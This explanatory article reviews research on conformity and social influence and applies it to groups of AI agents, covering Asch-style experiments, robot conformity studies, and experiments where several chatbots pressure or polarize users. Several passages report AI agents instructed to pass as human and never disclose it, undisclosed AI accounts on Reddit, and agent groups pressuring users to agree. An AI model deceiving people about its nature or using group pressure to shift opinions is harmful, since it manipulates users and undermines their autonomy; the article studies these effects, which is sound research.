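# How groups of AI agents influence the people who use them: polarization, bias and antisocial behaviour

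## How groups change minds, and where people meet groups of AI agents

An AI agent is a program that converses or acts under its own name. Most agents today run on a language model, a system that developers have trained on a very large amount of text so that it can write a plausible continuation of any text it receives. A person usually talks with one chatbot, but software can just as easily put them in a conversation with three or five agents, each with its own name and picture. If the agents all take the same side, they look to the user much like a group that has reached a consensus.

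Psychologists have studied what human groups do to a person in that position since the mid-twentieth century. Research on groups of agents is much newer and borrows most of its concepts from that work. Its basic question, which Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) pose in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, is whether agents that share an opinion can sway a user as a human group would. They see reasons for doubt, since agents often lack the empathy, credibility and authority that influence in human groups usually depends on. However, people have a well-established tendency to treat computers as social actors, which suggests that agents could have this influence.

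If agents have this kind of influence, it could do harm in at least three ways. A group of agents could make a person's opinions more extreme, as like-minded human groups often do to their own members. It could strengthen people's prejudices or make their systematic errors of judgment larger. It could also draw people into antisocial behaviour, meaning conduct that harms others or breaks norms of fair dealing, such as cheating or cruelty.

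### Asch's line experiments

The best-known evidence on human groups comes from Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College. In the procedure he described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), seven to nine male students sat in a classroom and compared the lengths of lines. On each round they saw one card with a single line and another with three, one of which matched it. The other two were off by at least three quarters of an inch. The students called out their answers in turn. All but one were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The one real subject sat next to last, so he heard nearly everyone else's answer before giving his own.

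People who judge these lines alone almost never get them wrong. Asch's full report, *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), gives an error rate of 0.7 percent for 37 students who wrote their answers down privately. The 123 students who faced a majority went wrong on 36.8 percent of the critical rounds. The rate ranged from 33.4 to 43.0 percent across three colleges, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Later accounts often quote a lower number. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychologists present their classic findings, puts it at about 32 percent, but 36.8 percent is the correct figure for the 123 students in the main experiment.

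Subjects varied widely around that average. About a quarter never went along with the majority, while slightly more than a quarter did so on eight or more of the twelve rounds. Most answers were correct, as Asch stressed, though textbook accounts tend to leave this out.

When one other person in the room answered truthfully, subjects erred only a quarter as often as they did against a unanimous majority. Even a dissenter who picked a worse line than the majority did reduced errors, to 9 percent. In another variant, the ally answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority, and subjects began to yield about as often as those who had never had support. In a group of AI agents, whoever sets up the group decides whether it includes a dissenter.

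Asch's finding has held up. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) ran his line task at the University of Bern as part of a study with 210 participants. They placed five confederates in each group and found an error rate of 33 percent, which fell to 25 percent when participants were paid for correct answers. They also cite a review of 44 strict replications averaging 25 percent, so Asch's own figure may be high. Their most relevant result for AI is the 38 percent conformity rate they measured on political questions, such as whether Swiss trade unions should have more power, because few people ask chatbots to judge line lengths.

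### Going along and being persuaded

When Asch interviewed his subjects afterwards, those who had gone along with the group gave different reasons. Some had concluded that the group must be right. Some had not wanted to spoil the results, and some took their disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves that they had to hide.

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) separated this mixture into two kinds of influence, a distinction the field still uses. Normative influence is influence to conform to what others expect, as when a person agrees in order to fit in or avoid ridicule. Informational influence is influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". The two usually occur together, but a person can also say things they don't believe to please friends, or learn a fact from an opponent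 they have no wish to please.

To separate them, Deutsch and Gerard reran the line task with 101 students and varied the social setting. Each student faced 24 critical rounds. Students sitting face to face with three confederates made an average of 7.08 errors in the majority's direction. In a second version, partitions hid the students from one another, and they answered by pressing buttons and saw the others' supposed answers as lights on a panel. Errors fell to 5.92. A third version kept the partitions but promised theatre tickets to the groups that made the fewest mistakes. Errors rose to 12.47, even though the prize rewarded accuracy. The prize seems to have added a sense of belonging. Seven of the fifteen students in that condition spontaneously mentioned an obligation to the others, and nobody in the comparison condition did.

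A person typing to several agents is more like the student behind the partition than the one in the classroom. The partition weakened the pressure to conform but did not remove it. Some of the remaining pressure was probably informational, though Deutsch and Gerard concede that many students did not realize their answers were anonymous. Having students write down their own judgment before seeing anyone else's helped far more than the partition did. Those students averaged fewer than three errors, even face to face.

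Another distinction is whether agreement lasts once the group has gone. In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) defines compliance as agreement given to win approval or a reward, or to escape disapproval. Compliance tends to last only while the influencer can observe it. In his doctoral research, Kelman gave schoolchildren a message about comic books that went against their views, then asked them to write essays on the subject. Strong encouragement and an assured reward produced the most agreement in the essays, but the children who had more freedom to write what they liked changed their private attitudes more.

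A private change of view is called conversion. In *Studies in Social Influence*, Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) define it as giving up a usual response and adopting another view, without necessarily noticing the change or being compelled to make it. They expected minorities to be its main cause. They argued that someone who disagrees with a majority compares answers and wonders why they differ, whereas a stubborn minority makes people look again at what they are judging.

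Moscovici and Personnaz showed 46 women students a blue slide that a confederate always called green. Some students read that 81.8 percent of earlier participants had agreed with the confederate, while others read that only 18.2 percent had. Very few in either group said "green" aloud. The students also reported the colour of the afterimage they saw on a white screen once the slide had gone. Among those who believed the confederate was in a minority, these reports shifted towards the afterimage that a green slide would leave. Moscovici and Personnaz called the phenomenon more suggestive than firmly established, and caution is appropriate for such an odd perceptual effect.

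The terms "compliance" and "conversion" have held up better than that experiment. In its broader sense, conversion means any private change of belief under social influence, whether a majority or a minority causes it. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, apply both terms to AI. The distinction matters there because a user who agrees with five agents at the end of a chat may have changed their mind or may just want the argument to stop.

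Pressure can also backfire by causing reactance, the motivation to restore a freedom that feels threatened, including the freedom to hold an opinion or none. According to *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (Fransen, Smit and Verlegh, 2015), reactance combines anger with counter-arguing and can arise even when the advice is in the listener's interest. In extreme cases, people move away from the position being urged on them, which psychologists call a boomerang effect. *When AI Talks in Groups* (NUS Computing, 2025) offers reactance as the explanation for an experiment in which five disagreeing agents persuaded people less than three did.

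### What each extra voice adds

If one voice has some effect, how much more do three or five have? The psychologist Bibb Latané proposed a general answer called social impact theory. The impact of other people on a target depends on their strength (status or ability, for instance), their immediacy (how close they are in space or time) and their number, and these factors multiply. For number alone, Latane and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, give the formula

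I = s × N^t

Here, I is the impact, N is the number of sources, and s is the impact of a single source in the given situation. The exponent t is less than one, so each additional source adds less than the one before.

If s = 1 and t = 0.5, impact grows as the square root of the number of sources. One source has an impact of 1, three have 1.73 and five have 2.24, so tripling the sources less than doubles the impact. The second and third sources add an average of about 0.37 each, and the fourth and fifth about 0.25 each.

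Latane and Wolf support the rule with two sets of data. In one, high school students did Asch's task against one to seven confederates. A single confederate produced conformity on about 14 percent of trials, and the rate grew roughly as the square root of the group's size. In the other, 1,008 people on a university campus signed a questionnaire about local newspapers. It already had up to twelve signatures, sometimes all under the same answer. One signature swayed 20 percent of those who would otherwise have disagreed. The effect then grew more slowly than in the first data set, with an exponent t of 0.38, so three sources have 1.52 times the impact of one, and five have 1.84 times.

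Asch's own numbers fit badly, as a comparison with the square-root version makes plain.

| Opponents | Impact if s = 1 and t = 0.5 | Errors in Asch's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.6% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 13.6% |
| 3 | 1.73 | 31.8% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 35.1% |
| 7 | 2.65 | 37.1% |
| 15 | 3.87 | 31.2% |

Under the rule, the first opponent should matter most. But in Asch's data the first hardly matters, the third matters a great deal, and conformity stops rising at about four. Latane and Wolf suggest that college students trusted their own eyes so much that the first two opponents only weakened their resistance, and it took more pressure to make them yield. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. Asch thought instead that people respond to a perceived consensus, which takes about three people to create and which additional people do little to strengthen.

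The formula has another limit that matters for AI. With any exponent t above zero, impact rises with N, so the formula cannot explain cases where five sources have less influence than three. Something else, such as reactance, has to account for those cases.

### One model, five characters

People in a room are easy to count as sources, but it is less clear what to count towards N when the sources are agents, because of how developers build them.

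An agent's persona is the character it presents, including a name, a way of talking, often a picture and sometimes a fixed opinion. The developer typically writes it as a short set of instructions that the user never sees. One set might describe Maya, a cautious nurse who distrusts self-driving cars. When the user writes a message, the software sends Maya's instructions and the conversation so far to the language model, and displays the reply under Maya's name. It then sends the same model the instructions for Tom, a retired engineer, along with the conversation, which now includes Maya's reply. After five such calls, the user has five messages from five characters, all written by the same model.

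A developer could also use a different model for each character or script some of the lines in advance, and the screen may look the same in every case. For social influence, a group of agents is any two or more that a user meets together and can see as a group, however they are built. But as Song and colleagues point out, each person in a human group is a distinct source of knowledge, while a developer can easily set up many agents on the same data. In that case, the number of agents has no bearing on whether they are right.

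### Where people meet several agents

People can meet groups of AI agents in companion apps, which they use for conversation and company. Character.AI introduced group chats in 2023, letting a user talk with several of its characters at once. Other products imitate a social network. On SocialAI, an app from 2024, the user is the only human, and AI followers reply to every post. Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026, was intended for agents to post and humans to watch.

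People also meet groups of AI agents in tools that put one question to several systems. Song and colleagues describe a research interface that combined Google Assistant with two other voice assistants. In February 2026 the search company Perplexity added Model Council, a feature that sends a query to several language models and merges their answers. A merged answer probably feels less like a crowd than a group chat does, but users may still learn from it that all the models agree. Lee and Lee also mention AI "teammates" at work and computer games whose characters run on language models. More such products are likely, since Anthropic and Google have both released frameworks that make them easier to build.

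Deliberate use of systems with several agents was still uncommon among Lee and Lee's 127 participants, who all lived in Britain or the United States. Of these, 68.5 percent had never used such a system, 15.0 percent had tried one briefly, and 6.3 percent used one frequently. The sample was small and came from an online panel, with an average age of 49, so it is a poor guide to how common such use is among teenagers, for example.

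It also leaves out encounters that people do not recognise. Bot accounts on social media can post under human-looking names, and a reader who sees a dozen agreeing comments may not know that programs wrote them. One experiment used undisclosed AI accounts on a Reddit debate forum, and it caused an outcry when it became public.

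## Can a group move people who know it is not real?

Someone who opens a group chat in a companion app usually knows that the other members are programs. It seems reasonable to think that this knowledge protects them from pressure to agree, however large the group is. People go along with a group either to win its approval or because they treat its members' views as evidence, and a program has no approval to give and no experience of its own to report.

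The literature often conflates two objections to this argument. The first is that people who know they are dealing with programs are still influenced to some extent. To show this, researchers only need to compare people who meet the programs with people who do not. The second is that people who know are influenced just as much as people who think the group is human. Testing this requires a comparison with people who believe they are dealing with humans, which many of the best-known experiments lack.

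### Computers as social actors

The argument assumes that people conform for reasons that no longer apply once they realise what they are facing. In the 1990s Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford, and his colleagues argued that much social behaviour towards machines is automatic. Their thesis, Computers Are Social Actors (CASA), is that people apply social rules to computers even though they know that computers do not warrant them. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) explains the evolutionary reasoning behind the thesis. For most of human history only living creatures, mainly other humans, showed rich social behaviour, so people evolved fast reactions to it. A computer that praises someone's work sets off the same reactions.

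The standard example is a 1994 experiment on politeness. Students took a lesson and a test on a desktop computer, which then displayed messages praising its own teaching. Some students rated the lesson on the same computer, others on an identical one in another room. People tend to be kinder when a teacher asks for feedback in person, and the students treated the computer the same way. Ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one, with only ten students in each condition.

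Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, came closer to testing conformity. They asked 56 students to rank twelve items, such as a flashlight and a quart of water, by their importance for surviving in a desert. Each student then discussed the items with a computer and ranked them again. The researchers derived the computer's ranking from the student's own, so that every student faced the same amount of disagreement. If a student put an item second, the computer put it fifth. Some students belonged to a blue team with a blue computer, while others worked as individuals alongside a green one. Separately, the researchers told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that only their own work would count.

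Students who expected to be evaluated together with the computer moved their final rankings closer to the computer's, but the team name made no difference. These students also rated the computer's information as better and friendlier, although everyone had read the same text. Similarly, people in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment conformed more when their group could win theatre tickets. This suggests that agents may have more influence in a game or work tool where they and the user share a score.

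Nass and colleagues showed that a program can sway people who know it is a program, and that the social setting changes how much. They also concluded that a computer teammate has the same effects as a human one. Their experiment cannot show this, because no student had a human teammate and they were comparing their results with other researchers' findings on human teams. Computers can influence behaviour as well as opinions. In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), people gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different computer.

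Heyselaar has since challenged the thesis by repeating the politeness experiment with 132 participants in the Netherlands. The replication followed the original scripts and found no difference, with an average of 5.7 on both computers. Heyselaar's explanation is that a computer that responded socially was new and strange in the early 1990s, and people have since become used to it. If that is right, the effect should fade for chatbots too.

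Heyselaar acknowledges another possible explanation: people today may assume that computers share data over a network, and so might have been polite on both machines. The averages fit this reading, since both new groups scored about as high as the polite group of 1994, although a comparison across three decades and two countries is weak evidence. The replication also covers only politeness and only desktop computers. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the thesis should still hold for language models, which are newer and give richer social cues than desktop computers, but this is an expectation rather than a finding. In any case, the evidence for automatic politeness is too weak to support a general claim that people cannot help treating agents as people.

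### Exclusion and cruelty in virtual settings

A program has no approval to give, but approval may matter less than how it feels to go without it. Psychologists study that feeling with Cyberball, an online game in which the participant tosses a ball with two other players. Excluded participants get the ball once or twice at the start and never again, as the psychologist Kipling Williams explains in Scientific American's *The Pain of Exclusion*. Among 1,486 people from 62 countries, those left out for a few minutes reported lower self-esteem and less sense of belonging, control and meaning, and they felt sad and angry.

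In *How low can you go?* (2004), Zadro, Williams and Richardson tried to make the exclusion harmless by convincing some participants that they were playing against a computer, while others thought the players were real people. Being left out lowered participants' reported sense of belonging, control, self-esteem and meaning about as much in both cases. In a second study, the researchers also told some participants that the other players, human or computer, were following a script and could not choose whom to throw to, but being left out still hurt about as much.

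This experiment does include people who believed they were dealing with humans, so it can help show whether knowing the truth reduces the effect, and it found no sign of a reduction. However, it measured how people felt, not whether they would agree with anyone. A person might dislike being ignored by a program and still not change an opinion to avoid it. Even so, the result undermines the idea that a program has nothing to threaten a user with, because a user who disagrees with several agents may well feel left out if they talk among themselves and ignore the user.

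People also react strongly to a virtual character in distress. *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) describes a virtual version of Milgram's 1960s experiments. In the originals, an experimenter told participants to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers in a memory test. The shocks were fake, but the participants did not know that, and in one version 65 percent of 40 people went all the way to 450 volts. The virtual version replaced the stranger with a computer-generated woman, and all 34 participants knew that neither she nor the shocks were real.

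Twenty-three participants could see and hear the woman, who protested more and more as the shocks got stronger. The other 11 received her answers only as text, and all of them gave the full 20 shocks. Six of the 23 who could see her stopped early, one of them after nine shocks. Afterwards, 12 of the 23 said they had wanted to stop, compared with one of the 11. The average heart rate of those who saw her rose from 70 to 78 beats per minute over the session, while in the text group it rose at first but fell back to about where it had started. Two participants stressed the correct answer while reading out the options, to help her.

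The experiment shows that people still react to a victim they know is not real. It can't show how much this knowledge weakens the reaction, because it had no condition in which people thought she was real. It also can't show that characters who appear only as text, like most chatbots, have little power to move people. The woman in the text condition never protested, so the effect of seeing her can't be separated from the effect of hearing her objections.

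The virtual character in that study was a victim, and the pressure to continue came from elsewhere. *An Embodied Perspective as a Victim of Sexual Harassment in Virtual Reality* (Neyret, Navarro and colleagues, 2020) used a virtual group to apply the pressure. Sixty male participants gave shocks to a virtual woman while three virtual men urged them on with claims such as that women always exaggerate. A week earlier, 20 of the participants had gone through a scene twice in which the same three men harassed a woman in a bar, first as one of the men and then as the woman. Another 20 had gone through it both times as one of the men, and the last 20 had only visited the empty bar.

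Those who had taken the woman's place later gave about half as many shocks as those who had twice been one of the virtual men. Those who had seen only the empty bar fell in between. So the male participants' willingness to go along with a group of virtual characters, which none of them believed was human, depended on how they had come to see that group. Neyret and colleagues did not run the experiment without the three virtual men, so they cannot say how many of the shocks were due to group pressure.

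### Robots in Asch's experiment

Robot versions of Asch's line task are a more direct test, since they measure agreement itself. In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) ran one with 60 adults at the University of Plymouth. Twenty judged the lines alone, 20 alongside three human confederates, and 20 alongside three humanoid robots, each 58 centimetres tall. The researchers gave the robots names and different voices, and programmed them to sometimes glance at the participant after answering.

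The human confederates had the usual effect. On the critical rounds, when the group answered wrongly, participants' odds of answering correctly were about a fifth of those of people working alone, and 83 percent of the errors matched the group's answer. The study detected no effect from the robots. Adults who sat with them did slightly better than those who sat alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

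Vollmer and colleagues also describe a similar result from 2014 by Jürgen Brandstetter and colleagues, who used four robots of the same model. The robots wore individual outfits and spoke with recorded human voices. Adults went along with human confederates but not with the robots, even when the lines were hard to tell apart.

These are the clearest cases in which a non-human group had less influence than a human one, and they are strong evidence that it matters whether the group is human. But the two kinds of group differed in more than what people knew about them. A small plastic robot does not look or sound like a fellow student, and participants may have doubted that it could see the lines properly. With 20 people per condition, the Plymouth experiment could also have missed a small effect.

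Children reacted differently when Vollmer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 43 pupils aged seven to nine, 21 of them alone and 22 with the robots. The children with robots made more errors on the critical rounds, and 74 percent of those errors matched the robots' answer. They did no worse than the children working alone on the other rounds, so distraction alone does not explain the errors. The children may have assumed that the adult running the session endorsed the robots' answers, in which case adult authority would partly explain the effect. The experiment did not test pupils with a group of other children, so it is unclear whether the robots were as influential as classmates would have been.

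Adults do conform to robots when the task has no obvious right answer. In a 2018 experiment by Nicole Salomons and colleagues, 30 people played a game of this kind with three robots. Participants who saw the robots' choices before settling on their own switched to match them 29 percent of the time, while those who did not see them ended up with the robots' answer 6 percent of the time. Many stopped following the robots after the robots got an answer wrong, which suggests they had been treating the robots as a source of information.

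Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) interpret the wider literature the same way in *More Isn't Always Better*. They write that people are less likely to conform to robots or virtual characters than to humans in simple perceptual tasks, but follow robots more readily when the task is uncertain, such as judging someone's emotions. Normative influence, the wish to fit in, is generally weaker with machines. Most of what people discuss with chatbots resembles the uncertain tasks more than Asch's line-judging task. Song and colleagues, for instance, had people discuss social issues with AI agents, and those who talked with several agents felt more pressure to agree than those who talked with one.

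### Believing that a human is there

In 2002 the social psychologist Jim Blascovich proposed a model that predicts when such differences should appear. In this model, a virtual character influences someone once its social presence passes a threshold. Believing that a human controls the character helps it pass the threshold, and so does realistic behaviour. A crude figure may be enough if people think a human is behind it, but a character they take for a program has to behave much more like a person to have the same effect. The threshold is also lower for automatic reactions than for deliberate ones.

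The model helps explain some of the results above. People feel hurt almost automatically when nobody throws them the ball, and believing that the other players were human made little difference. Adults resisted the robots when judging which line was longer, a task that leaves time to think. The model also implies that knowing agents are artificial should protect people less as the agents become more lifelike, because realistic behaviour can make up for the absence of a human. A weakness is that nobody can say in advance where the threshold lies, so the model can be made to fit many results after the fact.

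Jesse Fox and colleagues tested the model in 2015 with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier experiments. The 32 studies compared characters that people believed a human controlled with characters they believed a computer controlled. The supposed humans had more influence, and the gap was wider in tasks that involved cooperating or competing than in neutral ones. This is the broadest evidence that knowing a computer controls a character reduces its influence, although all the studies predate chatbots that can hold an ordinary conversation.

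Smaller studies point in the same direction. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) told people that the same interviewer was either a human or a computer. Those who thought it was human made more effort to engage or appease it. *One size fits all?* adapted a test of considerate behaviour for use with robots and found that people treated robots less considerately than they treat humans. Normative influence depends on this kind of concern for what others think, so it should weaken when people know that the others are programs.

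A group's influence also depends on whether people feel they belong to it, and people seem reluctant to feel that they belong with machines. In *Sharing a work team with robots* (2020), two samples of Americans, 1,003 and 969 people, imagined starting a new job in a team. They identified less with the team if it included a robot. People may react differently in a real job, but the result makes it doubtful that users see a group of agents as their own group merely because an app places them in it.

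Tsuchiya and Baba tested whether making agents seem more human would restore the pressure to conform. In their study, 348 participants recruited online received advice from AI systems on tasks such as predicting a stranger's income. They compared a plain presentation of three AI advisers with a more human-like one. Participants found the human-like advisers more useful in some tasks, but on average these advisers created no more pressure to conform than the plain ones. Human-like presentation may have little effect on people who know the advisers are not human.

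### Messages that carry an AI label

Informational influence should depend less on whether users know that an agent is a program, because they can learn from it either way. An argument can be sound whoever wrote it, and a model trained on a great deal of text can bring up facts that its user has never heard. These are reasons to doubt the original argument that a program's views are not evidence because it has no independent experience. Song and colleagues note that people often think AI agents have broad factual knowledge but little personal experience.

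Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested this with 1,601 Americans. Each read a message, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and told a third group nothing about the author. Everyone assigned to a policy read the same text, so the groups differed only in what they were told about its author. This makes the comparison much cleaner than one between robots and people.

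Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Messages labeled as written by AI moved people 1.04 points less than those labeled as written by a human, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and 0.11 points more than those with no label. Most participants believed the label, including 94.6 percent of those told the author was an AI and 89.3 percent of those told it was a human.

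The paper's title is more definite than these results justify. The 95 percent confidence interval for the AI label compared with the human label runs from 2.89 points less persuasion to 0.80 points more. The data are therefore compatible with the AI label removing nearly a third of the persuasive effect or none of it. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded people who did not believe the label, the gap grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063). But this removed 74 people from the human condition and only 29 from the AI condition, so the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. Older participants reacted less favourably to the AI label than to the human one, by 3.13 points.

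The label does not seem to have removed most of the persuasion, though it may have removed a little. The researchers chose topics on which few people hold firm views and had the model argue from evidence and expert opinion. They suggest that a label might weaken personal-sounding messages more. This matters for agents with personas. If an agent posing as a nurse describes a patient, the story loses its value as testimony once the reader remembers that the patient did not exist.

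The experiment also involved one message from one source. If a message persuades through its reasons, it makes sense that the author's identity hardly matters. A group can also persuade because several members agree, but how much their agreement counts depends heavily on who they are. A label might therefore weaken the effect of five agreeing agents more than that of a single good argument, though Gallegos and colleagues did not test this.

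### Agents that pass as human

People who don't know they are talking to AI agents can't be protected by that knowledge. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) put 905 participants into online teams of three without telling them that some teammates might be AI agents. Each team had ten minutes of text chat to work on a survival ranking, an ethical dilemma about self-driving cars or the plot of a film. Some teams were entirely human, and others included one or two agents, which the researchers had instructed to be either supportive or contrarian and never to reveal that they were artificial. The agents wrote casually, made occasional typing errors and replied at irregular intervals.

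At the end, participants said whether they thought each teammate was a human or an AI. They judged 30.8 percent of the agents to be AI, but also 27.6 percent of their human teammates, so they were barely more likely to suspect an agent than a person.

The agents still changed the mood of the teams. Yan and colleagues measured psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak up or make a mistake without being punished. Compared with people in all-human teams, people in teams with one contrarian agent scored 0.67 standard deviations lower, and those in teams with two scored 0.88 lower. Independent raters, who did not know which teams contained agents, rated the quality of the discussion 0.86 standard deviations lower with one contrarian agent and 0.59 higher with one supportive agent. However, people with a contrarian teammate improved more on the survival task than members of all-human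 teams did.

These effects remained when the researchers accounted for how well each participant had told agents from humans. They argue from this that disclosure alone would not be enough to deal with the influence of personas, but that goes further than their experiment allows. Guessing after the chat that Kevin was probably an AI is different from knowing it from the first message, and with detection this poor, many of the correct guesses must have been luck. Their data also contain some sign that the effects on safety and satisfaction varied with detection.

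None of the participants were told that the agents were AI, so the study shows how agents can influence people who take them for human, or have no particular reason to doubt it. To measure how much disclosure would reduce that influence, researchers would have to run the same agents with the same instructions and tell a random half of the participants that the agents are AI.

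## Experiments that put one person in a chat with several agents

To test whether a group of agents has more influence than a single agent, researchers have to vary only the number of agents. Song and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore, came close to doing this with groups of one, three and five. Lee and Lee, at the South Korean university UNIST, always used three agents and varied how many of them disagreed with the participant. Participants in both experiments knew they were talking with AI, so neither result depends on deceiving them about who was speaking.

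### The same arguments from one, three or five agents

Song and colleagues recruited adults online and randomly assigned them to talk with one, three or five agents. Participants learned beforehand from an instruction screen that the agents were AI and how many there would be. Each agent had a name and a cartoon face.

Participants discussed whether to allow self-driving cars on public roads and whether violent video games contribute to violence among young people. The agents took the participant's side on one question and the opposite side on the other. A separate host agent introduced each topic, asked everyone for their views and guided the discussion. The two conversations together lasted about 24 minutes on average.

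The researchers wrote the agents' arguments beforehand. For example, agents in favour of self-driving cars said that passengers could relax, accidents would become rarer and people who cannot drive would gain independence. In the larger groups the agents took turns presenting the arguments, while a lone agent presented all of them in the same order. OpenAI's GPT-4 added only short replies to what the participant typed, such as a follow-up question.

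Someone facing five opponents therefore heard the same case as someone facing one. This is the experiment's main strength, because larger groups usually make more arguments, and it is then hard to tell whether people respond to the arguments or to the number of speakers.

Before and after the conversations, participants answered five questions on each topic, such as how they would vote in a referendum on self-driving cars. They answered on a scale from 1 to 6 with no neutral option.

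### Two ways to score a change of opinion

Song and colleagues calculated two scores from these answers. Opinion change, written ΔO, is how far a person moved towards the agents' position. If O_pre and O_post are the person's average ratings before and after the conversations, then

ΔO = O_post − O_pre, if the agents supported the statement

ΔO = O_pre − O_post, if the agents opposed it

A positive score means that the person moved towards the agents, and a negative score means that the person moved away.

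The other score tracks extremity, the distance of an opinion from the neutral point of the scale, which here is 3.5. Song and colleagues call it polarization, but it describes a single person's opinion and says nothing about whether a population has split into camps. The change in extremity is

ΔP = |O_post − 3.5| − |O_pre − 3.5|

The two scores can come apart, as three imaginary participants illustrate.

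| Agents' position | Rating before and after | ΔO | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose the statement | 5, then 4 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 |
| Support the statement | 5, then 6 | 6 − 5 = 1 | 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 |
| Support the statement | 3, then 4 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |

All three people moved one point towards the agents. The one who met opposition became more moderate, and the one who met agreement became more extreme. The third went from 3 to 4 and was no more or less extreme than before, but had changed sides, which may be the most important change.

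### Three disagreeing agents moved people, but five did not clearly do so

When the agents disagreed with them, participants who faced three agents moved an average of 0.509 points towards the agents' position, while those who faced one agent moved an average of 0.161 points away from it. The gap of 0.67 points is statistically significant (p < 0.05) and fairly large, at about 0.7 standard deviations. The single agent failed to persuade people on average, but the small movement away from it could easily be chance.

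Participants who faced five disagreeing agents did not differ reliably from those who faced one. Song and colleagues suggest that three agents conveyed enough agreement to be persuasive, while five caused reactance.

However, the experiment found no reliable difference between three agents and five either. Two groups don't necessarily differ just because one beat a third group and the other did not. The experiment gives decent evidence that three disagreeing agents persuade better than one, but it doesn't settle whether five persuade less well than three.

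The effect also depended on the topic. On video games, three agents moved people 0.327 points towards the agents' position, while one agent moved them 0.219 points away from it. On self-driving cars, the number of agents made no detectable difference (p = 0.916).

### Five agreeing agents and extremity

When the agents agreed with the participant, extremity rose by 0.580 points with five agents and by 0.132 with three, a significant difference (p < 0.01). It rose by 0.252 with a single agent, which did not differ significantly from the result for five agents (p = 0.096) or three (p = 0.134).

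Three agents had less effect on average than one, which is strange if extra agreement makes people more extreme. Song and colleagues conclude that multiple agents can increase polarization. Their data support the narrower claim that five agreeing agents made opinions more extreme than three did, but don't establish that a group does this more than an ordinary chatbot that agrees with its user.

When agents agree with someone, moving towards them also means becoming more extreme, unless the person crosses the midpoint. Someone who starts at 5 and ends at 6 alongside supportive agents scores 1 on both ΔO and ΔP. The two scores should therefore have given similar results in this condition, but the number of agents had no significant effect on ΔO (p = 0.54) and a clear effect on ΔP. Perhaps some participants ended up on the opposite side from agents that had agreed with them, which would raise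 extremity while lowering ΔO. Or the researchers may not have used these ratings to decide which participants the agents agreed with. If people did cross over, some of the added extremity had little to do with agents reinforcing an existing view.

### Pressure to agree

After each conversation, participants also rated from 1 to 7 how the agents had influenced them. Statements such as "I felt like I had to agree" measured normative influence, while statements about accepting the agents' opinion because they were persuasive measured informational influence.

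Participants felt more pressure when there were more agents. In discussions of self-driving cars, average pressure was 3.129 with one agent and 3.833 with five. In discussions of video games, it was 2.919 with one and 3.717 with five. When the agents disagreed with the participant, three agents also created more pressure than one. Informational influence did not differ reliably in any comparison.

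Song and colleagues infer that a group of agents puts pressure on people without making its opinion seem better founded. They suggest that people assume the agents draw on the same system or data, and so take their agreement as repetition rather than independent support. This is plausible, but the experiment was not well suited to detecting informational influence. Every group presented the same arguments, so a larger group added only the information that more agents agreed. With about 30 people per experimental group, the study could also have missed a modest difference.

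The pressure was mild for most people. Even with five agents, the average pressure rating was below the middle of the scale. When Song and colleagues asked participants to say in their own words whether they had felt any pressure to agree, one person in the single-agent group (3 percent) said they had, as did four in the three-agent group (12 percent) and six in the five-agent group (20 percent).

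Some of those who did feel it described being left out, as excluded players do in Cyberball. One compared the five agents to a high school clique, "mean girls but with AI". Participants reported this exclusion almost only when the agents disagreed with them.

These answers fit poorly with the idea that five agents caused reactance. If they had, five disagreeing agents should have felt more coercive than three, but average ratings of felt pressure were 3.848 with three agents and 3.750 with five. Only two more people mentioned pressure in their own words with five agents than with three. Reactance should also have made five agents less persuasive, but among people whose agents disagreed with them, the share who said their opinion had changed at least somewhat rose from 18 percent with one agent to 29 percent with three and 37 percent with five. If five agents did provoke resistance, the people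 who resisted seem to have been unaware of it. Song and colleagues did not measure reactance directly, and they recommend that future studies do so.

### Weak points in the experiment

The paper gives its sample size as 93 in one place and 94 in another. The larger figure is probably right, because 104 people enrolled, of whom two did not finish and eight failed an attention check. The discrepancy seems to come from the three-agent group, which has 32 members in the description of the sample and 33 in some of the results.

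A more serious error affects the ratings of felt pressure. The paper prints the same averages, 2.935 with one agent and 3.750 with five, for both agreeing and disagreeing agents. Every participant had one conversation of each kind, so these averages should match the averages by topic when combined. They don't, so at least one pair must be wrong. Based on the figures by topic, the correct pair would be about 3.11 and 3.80. The gap would still be about 0.7 points, so the finding on pressure still holds.

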